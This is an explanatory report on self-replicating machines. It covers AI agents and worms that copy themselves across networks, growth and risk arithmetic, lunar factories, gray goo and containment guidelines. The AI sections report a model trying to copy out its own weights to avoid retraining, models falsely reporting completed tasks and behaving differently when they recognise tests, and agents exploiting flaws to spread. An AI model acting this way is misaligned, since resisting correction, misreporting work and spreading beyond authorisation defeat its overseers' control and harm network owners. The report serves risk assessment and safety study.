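Some critics question what is new about self-replicating AI, since worms have copied themselves for decades. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. The Palisade team has acknowledged that many viruses can already copy themselves but, according to Euronews (2026), replied that this was probably the first time anyone had shown an AI model exploiting vulnerabilities to copy itself onto a new server. Even if it was, that doesn't make the model more dangerous than an ordinary worm.

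*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI agents could make worms harder to stop. An ordinary worm can exploit only the software flaws its author chose in advance, so security updates can stop it. An AI agent could look for weaknesses in each computer and try another approach if the first failed, so fixing one flaw would still leave it other ways in.

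The researchers, from the University of Toronto and three other institutions, built such a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. In 15 runs of seven days each, they released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The worm also read security advisories during the runs, which allowed it to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

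In this test, unlike Palisade's, the worm had to find its own targets. But it searched a small network, and the researchers had given every machine on it a common weakness. They also chose not to make the worm good at hiding, and they left technical details out of the paper so that criminals could not easily reproduce it.

The figure of 20.4 also needs care because only machines with a GPU ran the model. The others ran the worm's software and sent their queries to a GPU machine that the worm already controlled. By the Fudan team's definition, which requires a copy to work independently of the original, many of these were not full copies. Disconnecting all the infected GPU machines would leave the rest without a model to plan new actions, although one surviving GPU machine could serve them again.

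The AI worm was also slow, reaching about 20 machines in a week during the experiment. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which carried no AI, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Worms without AI seem likely to remain faster wherever a single flaw is widespread. The AI worm's advantage is on mixed networks, where a worm that relied on one flaw would not spread very far.

Guan and colleagues agree with the Fudan team about why earlier tests made small models look harmless. They argue that small models can reason well enough to attack a network but lack detailed knowledge, and that good agent software can supply much of it. A developer who tests a model with simple software may therefore underestimate what others will be able to do with it.

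### Small models on household devices

Anthropic's October 2026 study examined whether self-replicating AI needs GPUs. Zhou and Freeman ran several separate experiments, which are easy to conflate in a summary.

In one experiment, researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and divided Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, among them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers divided up and installed the model themselves. The experiment therefore shows that cheap devices can run a model of this size, though very slowly, but not that a model can install itself on them.

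In another experiment, an agent running on a model with 9 billion parameters tried to install a working model on nine types of hardware, and succeeded on eight. Here too, the model it installed, Llama 3.1 8B, was different from its own. Zhou and Freeman see the agent's ability to work out unfamiliar devices as an advantage over ordinary malware, whose author has to prepare for each type of device in advance.

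In the third experiment, an end-to-end test, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, placed an AI worm on one of them and told it to spread. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven machines in the other. With so few trials, a true success rate of anywhere from about 40 to 95 per cent could plausibly have produced this result. According to the Chinese report, GLM-5.2 was spreading a model with 8 billion parameters. As in Palisade's result for Opus 4.6, a strong model copied a weaker one onto the new machines.

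The weaker model couldn't have carried on in the same way. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expect that replicators small enough to carry their own weights could follow soon after.

Small models also did better when they could leave notes for later copies. The success rate on the installation task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A test of only one generation could therefore underestimate how well later ones would do. Most of the experiments described here either stopped after one copy or used copies that inherited only the original files and instructions.

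Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system: "The experiment was engineered to succeed, and even then ..." Kurtzer noted that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread and that the target machines required no login.

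He is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across real household devices. Zhou and Freeman say only that small models may be months away from doing so. They call their results an upper bound because their test required no login, but that condition is somewhat realistic, since some cheap devices really are poorly secured. Their forecast is weaker. It assumes that past progress will continue, and it predicts only when small models will pass this test, in which the researchers had already given them access.

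### Ability and inclination

Kurtzer's complaint that the researchers told the programs to spread applies to nearly every experiment in this field, and the instruction is deliberate. Air and colleagues distinguish between *capability*, whether a system can replicate if it tries, and *propensity*, whether it tries. Most researchers measure capability and try to keep propensity from affecting the result. In the METR tests, when an agent wrote "I cannot complete this task", a person replaced the sentence with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the agent continue.

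How much the instruction matters depends on who starts the copying. A criminal who wants an AI worm will tell the agent to spread, just as the researchers did, so the instruction is a realistic part of the test for that threat. Some of the experts in the Live Science article consider criminals the greater worry. If the concern is that a system might copy itself without being asked, the test is not enough, because it shows whether the system can copy itself but not whether it would do so without an instruction.

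Besides the Fudan team's shutdown test, there is some evidence on whether AI systems try to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues summarise several studies. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. In another, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

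Researchers had arranged these situations to see whether they would provoke copying. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its ordinary evaluations, even though success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. So far, the ability seems to have grown much faster than any tendency to use it unprompted. Some laboratories now build pressure into their tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report on 13 models, added a self-replication scenario in which the system has limited resources and faces persistent threats of termination.

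A model's inclination to copy itself is harder to measure than its ability to do so, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. During RepliBench, some models identified their surroundings as simulated and refused to finish the task. Others reported completing a task when they had done nothing. A model might therefore hold back in a test but copy itself in the real world, or copy itself in a test only because it is treating the test as a game.

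A risk manager may as well assume that an open-weight model is inclined to copy itself, since anyone can tell it to and anyone with the weights can train it not to refuse. Inclination matters more for a model with private weights, because outsiders can't retrain it freely and the developer can watch what it does. To copy itself, such a model would also have to get its weights out of the developer's computers, a step that neither Palisade's test nor Anthropic's included.

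## Estimating how fast copies multiply and how much harm they could do

A replication test measures how often one machine succeeds in making one copy. A risk manager needs to know how many machines there will be next month or next year, and how much damage they could do together. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but the estimate is difficult because a small change in one input can make the difference between a population that dies out and one that takes over every computer it can reach.

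### Growth without a limit

If every machine keeps working and every copy makes further copies, the population doubles at regular intervals:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the number of machines at the start, t is the time that has passed, T is the doubling time and N(t) is the number of machines at time t.

The robot cell has a doubling time of 60 days, so one cell becomes 2^(365/60), or about 68, in a year. This formula assumes smooth growth. If all the cells finished their copies on the same days, there would be 64 from day 360 through the end of the year. If the copies couldn't build more cells, the original would make six in a year and the company would own seven.

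The copying agent doubles in number every 5 days, which gives 64 copies after 30 days and 4,096 after 60. If cleaning one infected computer costs $500, the total rises from $32,000 on day 30 to about $2 million on day 60.

*Are self replicating machines feasible* gives the population after n generations as (1 + x)ⁿ, where x is the number of copies each machine makes per generation. Starting from one machine, the population passes 1,000 in ten generations if each machine makes one copy (doubling the population each time), and in seven if each makes two.

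### What a limit does to the curve

The robot cell cannot make its own motors. Suppose the supplier can deliver enough for four new cells every 60 days. The limit makes no difference at first, because there are too few cells to use all the motors. The company has eight cells on day 180, as it would without the limit. After that it gains four cells per round instead of doubling, and on day 360 it has 20 cells instead of 64. If the supplier had sold the company a single batch of ten sets of motors and then stopped, growth would have ended at 11 cells.

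High closure doesn't remove this limit. A plan for a lunar factory, published in *Space Solar Power Review*, required only 10 per cent of each copy's mass to come from Earth. But one factory grows into 2ⁿ − 1 copies plus the original after n generations, so the shipments must also double every generation.

The copying agent needs vulnerable computers with enough memory. As it takes them over, more of its attempts reach computers that already have a copy, and growth slows. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve:

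N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × 2^(−t/T))

K is the largest number of copies that the surroundings can support, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The results for one original agent are as follows:

| Day | No limit | 1,000 suitable computers | 1 million suitable computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 90 | 262,144 | 996 | about 208,000 |
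| 120 | 16.8 million | 1,000 | about 944,000 |

On day 30 the three populations are almost the same size, so someone observing only the first month could not tell which limit applied. The agent takes half of the 1,000 computers by day 50 and half of the million by day 100, so a limit 1,000 times higher only doubles the time it needs to reach the halfway point.

### The reproduction number

The doubling formula assumes that copying works. When attempts can fail, it is more useful to start with the reproduction number, which epidemiologists also use for diseases. It is the average number of working copies that one machine makes before it stops:

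R = a × p

Here a is the number of attempts each machine makes and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If R is above one, each generation tends to be larger than the last. If R is below one, the population dies out, and one original leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) machines in total, including the original. That is two machines when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9.

Suppose each copy makes three attempts. At a success rate of 33 per cent, which two models reached in Palisade's tests, R is 0.99 and the population slowly dies out. At 81 per cent, the best rate in those tests, R is 2.43 and the tenth generation contains about 7,200 copies. With a fourth attempt at 33 per cent, R would rise to 1.32 and the population would grow.

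One of the 33 per cent results came from 16 successes in 48 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 47 per cent, which puts R between about 0.65 and 1.4. The result therefore doesn't show whether such a population would grow, even under test conditions.

Chance also matters when there are only a few copies. If each machine makes three attempts to copy itself and 40 per cent succeed, R is 1.2, yet a population starting from one machine still has a 56 per cent chance of dying out because the early copies happen to fail. If one escaped agent disappears without spreading, that is therefore weak evidence that the next one will also disappear.

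R does not include time. To convert it into a doubling time, one also needs g, the average time between a machine's creation and the creation of its copies:

T ≈ g × ln 2 / ln R

The copying agent's doubling time of 5 days would fit an R of 2.43 and a g of about 6.4 days, but other combinations of R and g would fit equally well.

### From laboratory rates to field rates

The number of attempts, three, is invented, and it affects the result as much as the success rate does. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. An agent that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. Even at 6 per cent, the lowest success rate in Palisade's chain of copies, that would produce about 14 new copies, provided the agent didn't run out of suitable targets.

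Outside the laboratory, a copy would probably run short of suitable computers, because nobody would point it to them. So p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, must include the chance that the target is suitable. If only one computer in 100 is, a success rate of 81 per cent falls to 0.81 per cent, and a copy needs about 124 attempts to replace itself. Field rates could be higher than this suggests, however, because Air and colleagues did not train any model for replication or tune their software to particular open-weight models, and a determined criminal might do both.

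The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator in which Palisade applied its measured times and success rates to an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, and it is a very loose one because the real copies ran a weaker model than Opus. Anthropic estimates a doubling time "of days" for a future replicator, which is over 20 times slower.

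### Why the usual risk table fails

Many companies record risks in a table with probability along one side and severity along the other. A hazard's position in the table determines how urgently someone must deal with it. This works fairly well for a fixed number of machines that fail separately, but self-replicating machines can grow in number and their failures can be linked.

Take the number of machines first. Suppose a robot cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, the same as the welding robots in the earlier example. The company has one cell when it fills in the table, so it expects 0.001 injuries a year. To allow for growth, it should instead add up the time that all the cells spend running:

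running time = (number at the end − number at the start) × T / ln 2

This comes to about 16 cell-years in the first year, with 0.016 expected injuries. If growth continued without limit, the second year would add about 1,070 cell-years and roughly one serious injury. The original entry was too low by a factor of 16 in the first year and about 1,000 in the second, even though the risk per cell stayed the same.

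An annual review would therefore come too late. The number of copies of the copying agent would double 73 times in a year, enough to use up every computer on Earth many times over. It would make more sense to schedule reviews by the number of doublings than by the calendar.

The other problem is that copies share defects. Consider 64 robot cells, each with a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous failure this year. The table below compares two cases. In the first, the cells fail independently. In the second, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 64 have inherited a fault that makes them fail.

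| | Independent failures | One inherited fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 47% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in a billion | 1% |

Both cases have the same expected number of failures, so multiplying probability by severity gives them the same score. But a company that can repair three cells at a time, and would be overwhelmed by ten, faces almost no risk of disaster in the first case and a 1 in 100 chance in the second.

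Ordinary products also share design faults, which is why car makers recall whole models. Copies can inherit manufacturing faults as well, such as a bent guide rail that produces crooked frames. The number of cells affected depends on when the fault appears. If one of the four cells present on day 120 develops it and passes it on to every copy it makes from then on, a quarter of the population, or 16 cells, will have the fault by day 360. If the fault first appears on day 300, in one of 32 cells, only two will have it by day 360. A company that records which cell built which can work out which ones to inspect.

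### NASA's lunar factory

The best-known growth estimate for a physical machine comes from a ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1980. Self-replication was appealing because it was fast. Freitas and Merkle recount that an earlier NASA working group had considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. Self-replicating machines would take less than 20 years, compared with 6,000 years for machines that did not replicate.

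The 1980 team proposed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, spend a year unpacking itself and then make its own mass in new machinery every year. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) calls both figures "strawman" values, meaning provisional ones put forward for discussion. The seed's mass was roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered. Estimates for its individual components added up to between 63 and 146 tons.

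The team calculated growth in two ways. In the slower version, each factory builds its own copy, and the number doubles every year. In the faster one, all existing factories build the next copy together, so it starts work sooner.

| Working years | Factories, slower version | Tons a year | Factories, faster version | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1.2 million |
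| 18 | 131,072 | 13.1 million | 36.9 million | 3.7 billion |

The study's claim that the factory could match the industrial output of all humanity in 18 years depends on the faster version. The slower version gives a figure about 280 times lower from the same seed and copying time. The 18 years are also working years, each of which takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the lunar night. The robot cells would also multiply much faster if they cooperated. Two cells could finish the next copy in 30 days and three could finish the one after that in 20, giving about 250 cells in a year instead of 68.

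Two participants in the study, Taneja and Walsh, doubted the estimate because factories packed side by side eventually run out of room. A factory enclosed by its neighbours cannot build another next to itself, so growth continues only around the edge. The team replied that enclosed factories could still pass materials outwards, so growth need not slow until the surroundings or the design imposed a limit.

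Supplied parts are a more serious difficulty. The team found that the last few per cent of closure took far more resources than the rest. One design could reach 90 per cent closure by processing at most 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product, but needed nearly 3,000 kilograms to reach 100 per cent. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent of each factory on the Moon and import the rest. At 95 per cent, each copy would need 5 tons from Earth. The 511 copies in the slower version's tenth year would have required about 2,550 tons, more than 25 times the mass of the original seed. The growth table holds only if the factory reaches full closure or the number of rocket launches grows as fast as the number of factories.

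The copying time is also uncertain. A rival proposal in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) described a 37-ton installation that would duplicate only its main equipment in 90 days. At that rate, this equipment would multiply 16-fold every year instead of doubling.

Others doubted whether the factory would work at all. Freitas and Merkle cite an engineer who heard from the heads of two robotics groups that self-replication was too hard, would take too long to develop and wasn't needed for their missions. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, had said in 1979 that development might take "a decade or so". That was far too optimistic, and no growth formula would have corrected it, because such formulas estimate what would happen if the machine worked, not whether anyone can build it.

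### Runaway nanomachines

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines might escape, feed on living things and turn them into more machines, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". No such machine exists, but Robert Freitas, who took part in the NASA study and co-edited its report, renamed the scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he used arithmetic similar to the study's to estimate how fast it could happen.

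He began with a growth formula for mass:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the time a machine needs to make its own mass. The formula uses e (about 2.72) instead of 2 because it treats each component as starting work as soon as it is finished. Freitas estimated that the smallest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and take 100 seconds to copy itself. The carbon in all living things would be enough to build about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. By the formula, a single machine and its copies would reach that mass in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

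He then looked for physical limits on how fast the machines could spread and copy themselves. Machines drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could cut this to six hours. Existing designs for such machines contain a higher proportion of sulphur than living things do, and collecting enough of it might make copying up to 41 times slower.

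Waste heat was the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is therefore

t_last = E / (P_out − P_sun)

where E is the heat released during that doubling, P_out is the power the Earth radiates at the highest temperature the machines can tolerate, and P_sun is the power it absorbs from the Sun. If the planet warms by only 4°C, P_out is barely larger than P_sun, and the last doubling takes about 20 months. If it warms to the boiling point of water, the time falls to about 12 days, but the heat would then interfere with the chemistry the machines depend on.

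In an intermediate case, the average temperature reaches 27°C. Growth is unrestricted until the machines make up about 0.001 per cent of the mass of all living things, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Freitas concluded that there would be time to detect the machines and deploy defences. But the heat limit protects any particular place much less than it protects the planet as a whole, because 0.001 per cent of all living matter is 50 million tonnes, and by his formula well-distributed machines could reach that mass in under two hours.

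The limit comes from ordinary thermodynamics. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies the same principle to any technological civilisation whose energy use keeps growing exponentially. Critics have focused on the figures Freitas used. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that 100 megajoules per kilogram was Drexler's estimate for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy. Plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. Finney also found the 20-month case absurd because it requires the machines to grow slowly to avoid warming the planet noticeably, when people would notice the machines consuming it anyway.

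McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether the machines would need to convert everything they destroyed. They might turn a tenth of the living matter into copies and cut up or store the rest. Most of the heat would then be released later or not at all, and the destruction could spread about ten times faster than Freitas calculated. A risk manager who limits the number of copies may therefore not limit the harm they do.

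The danger may also be smaller than the calculation implies for other reasons. A single tiny machine would have to move around, protect itself from sunlight and chemicals, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever it found and build copies. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a 2004 paper in which Drexler himself and Chris Phoenix argued that factories based on nanotechnology don't need free-roaming replicators, and that people could build such devices only "with great difficulty and little incentive". Freitas agreed that the replicators were unnecessary but thought somebody might build them anyway.

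Finney and McCluskey both thought Freitas had treated detection as the hard part and defence as relatively easy. One of his proposed defences would need about 10²¹ microscopic robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney doubted that anyone could build such a system before someone built the much simpler machines it was meant to stop. McCluskey pointed to AIDS and wildfires, where early detection has often failed to prevent serious damage.

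## Containing physical machines that build copies

If escaped machines would be as hard to stop as Finney and McCluskey feared, preventing unwanted copies is better than hunting them down. Containment means any measure that stops a machine from making copies or keeps its copies in an authorised place. Engineers have proposed withholding parts or instructions, preventing copies from inheriting changes, counting generations and restricting where copying happens. Most of these proposals concern machines that nobody has built, so evidence about the drawbacks and failures of these measures comes largely from calculation and experience with living organisms.

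### Withholding a part

When a replicator depends on supplied parts, a design Freitas and Merkle call a "vitamin architecture", the supplier can limit the number of copies. Ellery and Eiben give one of the more detailed plans in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, where they propose withholding two supplies from a replicator on the Moon.

The first supply is ordinary salt. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, and the machine needs both for the chemistry that produces its magnets, glass and plastics. Without magnets, it can't make motors, so people on Earth could stop the copying by no longer sending salt. The second supply is a group of metals, including tungsten, nickel and cobalt, which would come from asteroid debris at a central site near the lunar south pole. Without them, the machine can't make tool steel or the vacuum tubes in its electronics.

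Ellery and Eiben point out that central depots become bottlenecks as the population grows, and that the salt switch wouldn't work on Mars. Their design also recycles many of its chemicals, so a cut-off might take time to work. Withholding a part leaves existing machines running. To stop those as well, the owner would have to withhold something they use up, such as a special fuel.

The obvious weakness is that a machine, or a person helping it, may get the part elsewhere. The Foresight Institute's June 2000 guidelines on molecular nanotechnology, the building of products molecule by molecule, recommend making machines depend on artificial "vitamins" that don't exist in any natural environment. That would stop a machine loose in a forest from copying itself, but not one that can buy parts, because motors don't exist in nature either and any industrial supplier sells them.

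### Sending the instructions from outside

In the broadcast architecture, a central computer stores the plans and sends a stream of simple commands to many constructors. Each command might move an arm a short distance or close a gripper. The constructors carry out the commands without storing them, so none can build anything without the computer.

For microscopic constructors, Drexler suggested sending the commands as pressure pulses. Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a living cell. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which are much simpler structures that build proteins. The 1980 NASA study also considered having people on Earth direct the lunar factory.

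Transmitting instructions to a constructor instead of storing plans inside it may make the machine cheaper, whereas most safeguards make a machine more expensive. The constructor needs less memory and no equipment for interpreting plans. Operators can also switch every constructor to a new product by changing the transmission.

The drawback is that every constructor depends on one source. If the central computer fails, all production stops. If it sends a faulty command, every constructor makes the same mistake at once, as with the 64 robot cells that shared a defect. Somebody might also take over the transmission or send a false one, so later versions of the Foresight guidelines suggest encrypting transmissions.

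The safeguard also requires that the constructors cannot record the commands they receive. A microscopic arm has nowhere to store them, but an industrial robot usually has plenty of memory. If it stores the commands for one complete copy, it can replay them after the broadcast stops.

### Preventing inherited changes

The 2000 guidelines recommend encrypting the plans so that any copying error will "randomize" the blueprint instead of passing to later generations. Suppose one wrong digit in an unencrypted plan lengthens a girder from 10 centimetres to 11. The copy might still work and pass the longer girder on. With a suitable cipher, one wrong digit in the encrypted plan would turn a whole block into nonsense when the machine decrypted it, and that line of machines would end. Some common encryption methods don't give this protection, because one wrong bit in the encrypted file produces only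 one wrong bit in the plan.

Encryption protects less well against people. A machine that works alone must carry the key to its own plans, so someone who takes it apart could decrypt the plans, change them and encrypt them again. A digital signature would be stronger, because the machine could check that its owner had approved the plans without holding the secret needed to approve new ones. An attacker would then also have to disable the check.

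Ellery and Eiben prefer to correct errors. The simplest method is to store three copies of the plans, which triples the memory required, and use the majority value for each bit. If each bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two copies are wrong at a given bit is about three in a trillion. Spacecraft use a more efficient code that adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data. It can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each block and needs only about 14 per cent more memory. Designers can combine several such codes, and each addition reduces the error rate much faster than it increases the memory required.

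The longer the plans, the lower the error rate must be. A 10-gigabyte file contains 80 billion bits. At one error per billion bits, which spacecraft engineers routinely achieve, each copy would contain about 80 errors. At one error per million billion bits, the rate that Ellery and Eiben consider desirable, about one copy in 12,500 would contain any errors. Ellery and Eiben still expect some divergence in a growing population.

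Neither method detects a fault in the hardware, such as the robot cell's bent guide rail. Someone has to measure each new machine to find such faults, preferably against an outside standard, because the parent machine may itself be crooked. Machines may also change by learning. Ellery and Eiben would prevent this by fixing the settings of a machine's neural circuits before it starts work. But 3D-printed circuits vary slightly and need some adjustment, and any means of adjusting them could also let the machine learn.

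### Limiting the number of generations

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) uses the telomere, a cap on the end of a chromosome, as a model for limiting how many times a machine can copy itself. In human cells, telomeres lose 50 to 200 DNA letters at each division. When they become too short, typically after about 50 divisions, the cell stops dividing.

A machine could carry a counter that falls by one, in both parent and copy, each time it reproduces. If the counter started at three, one machine would become eight and then copying would stop. If it started at 50, roughly the number of times a human cell can divide, one machine could become about a million billion, so the starting number has to be small.

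A rule that limits only the number of generations would slow growth but not stop it, because the original cell and its earlier descendants could go on building. Suppose the robot cell's owner allows three generations but doesn't limit how many copies each cell makes. There would be 42 cells after 360 days instead of 64, and 299 after 720 days instead of 4,096.

Such a counter needs very few resources, but it fails badly. Between 85 and 90 per cent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps, and most of the rest lengthen them in another way. Ellery concludes that machines with counters are vulnerable to the same kind of runaway growth. If one machine's counter sticks, that machine keeps multiplying while the others stop, and its descendants inherit the fault. Ellery and Eiben therefore suggest giving the counter extra protection against copying errors by storing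 several copies of it and taking a majority vote.

### Sealed premises and supervised production

Some self-replicating machines never need to leave the place where they reproduce. Freitas and Merkle suggest keeping replicators inside a controlled factory and sending out only products that can't replicate. A medical device for use inside the body, for example, would be made in such a factory and would be smaller and simpler than one that had to copy itself.

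The cost of containing a self-replicating machine depends largely on its size. An ordinary wall will hold a machine tool weighing several tonnes, while a microscopic replicator would need airtight rooms and careful staff. In both cases, the plans could leave the building as a computer file, and someone could build the machine elsewhere.

Other machines have to work outside. Researchers who evolve robots combine or alter the digital plans of successful ones and build the results, hoping to get designs suited to places such as mines or nuclear plants. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) proposes that these robots reproduce only in one or a few supervised centres. Experimental facilities in Cambridge and Bristol already work somewhat like this. In a typical design, 3D printers make the body, and robot arms add processors, batteries, sensors and motors from storage.

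A centre that builds the robots lets people intervene at several stages. They can inspect a new robot's plans and delete them before building anything, limit the number of robots built each day, test every robot before releasing it, and shut the centre down. They can also keep a complete family tree of the robots. But closing the centre doesn't stop the robots that have already left.

Eiben and colleagues consider how evolving robots might escape this control. They think it very unlikely that robots would find another way to reproduce, but suggest requiring a controlled ingredient as a backup. They consider it more realistic that robots would stop reporting what they are doing, so they propose that each carry a tamper-proof recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Robots with big eyes or appealing movements might also survive because staff hesitate to switch them off, and people might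 come to believe that the robots deserve protection as a form of life.

The main drawback of central production is slow growth because, as at UBTECH's factory, output doesn't rise with the number of robots. Ellery and Eiben rejected it for the Moon, where they wanted about two million machines within 13 generations, because it "drastically reduces the attractive aspects of self-replication". Eiben, who contributed to both papers, could reasonably recommend central production for evolving robots because their purpose is to produce better designs, which doesn't require exponential growth.

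The two papers are harder to reconcile on evolution. Ellery and Eiben doubted that people could allow some evolution and still control it, and warned that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of safety. Eiben and colleagues accept evolution and try to supervise it. They concede that nobody can yet predict how a population of robots would evolve in the real world, so their proposal relies heavily on testing each robot before release.

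### The Foresight Guidelines

The first organised attempt to turn such design choices into rules began in February 1999, when the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California. The 12 participants included Eric Drexler, Ralph Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Neil Jacobstein, who led most of the later revisions. The Foresight Institute announced the first public version of the guidelines in June 2000 (*Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*), two months after the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned about self-replicating technologies in Wired. Jacobstein invited Joy to comment on a draft, and Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

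The only design the 2000 version firmly prohibits is an artificial replicator that can replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It discourages evolution, as well as mutation outside sealed laboratories, but prohibits neither. It also recommends an audit trail of all copying and lists possible safeguards, including withholding parts, broadcasting instructions to the machines, setting expiry dates, and wiring the controls so that pieces of a machine can't work separately.

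In 2004, the fourth version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines adopted Drexler and Phoenix's argument that factories don't need replicators. It asks developers to design manufacturing systems without self-replicating machines and to use such machines for other purposes only in approved, controlled circumstances. It also turns the guidelines into scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5.

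The sixth version of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) focuses on "autonomous replicators", which contain both the machinery and the instructions to build devices like themselves. This definition excludes constructors that receive their instructions by broadcast. Jacobstein thought that responsible organisations could make such machines very safe, and that some might be needed for defence against hostile replicators.

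The guidelines stayed voluntary partly because their drafters feared that strict rules would drive research underground or handicap the countries that obeyed them. They also feared that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01 per cent. They didn't endorse a treaty and hoped that self-regulation would reduce the need for outside controls, although they expected later versions of the guidelines to become specific enough to be enforced by law. Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

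The Foresight guidelines won some support. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, was the first company to endorse them, and its chief executive wanted funding agencies to require a pledge of compliance. Foresight's representatives also influenced a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2003, which called for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards or guidelines. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) includes the proceedings of a two-day workshop on such standards. But regulators had no dangerous replicator to inspect, and developers could give themselves full marks on the guidelines' scorecard without providing any proof.

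### Are the guidelines aimed at the wrong machine?

Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur and lawyer, complained in 2006 that the guidelines treat self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet "nearly half of the guidelines deal either explicitly or implicitly with self-replication". She proposed a treaty organisation with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicators. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added that any system for defending the world against malicious replicators would have to replicate too.

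Lewis (2009) argues in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* that accidental runaway replication is a distraction, that self-replicating nanotechnology is decades away, and that no laboratory yet needs rules for containing it. He thinks it would be better to focus on surveillance and on how people will earn a living if machines can make everything. Phoenix and Drexler were likewise less concerned about runaway replication than about weapons, which they thought would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

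Freitas still favours a ban, because someone might build the machine even if it isn't needed. In 2000, he proposed an international moratorium on autonomous replicators that forage for their own materials. It would have exempted biological organisms and computer simulations, and would not have restricted safer designs such as broadcast machines. He compares this to the law on pyrotechnics, which lets anyone buy a highway flare but restricts plastic explosives to specialists. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

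Freitas has the better argument on the ban. If nobody needs the machine, a narrow ban would barely restrict legitimate developers. It won't stop a determined criminal, so he also wants monitoring and defences, which would be expensive. Rothblatt and Lewis are more persuasive on priorities, because a rule about natural environments doesn't cover the robot cell, which can't survive in a forest but could multiply in an industrial estate.

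### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

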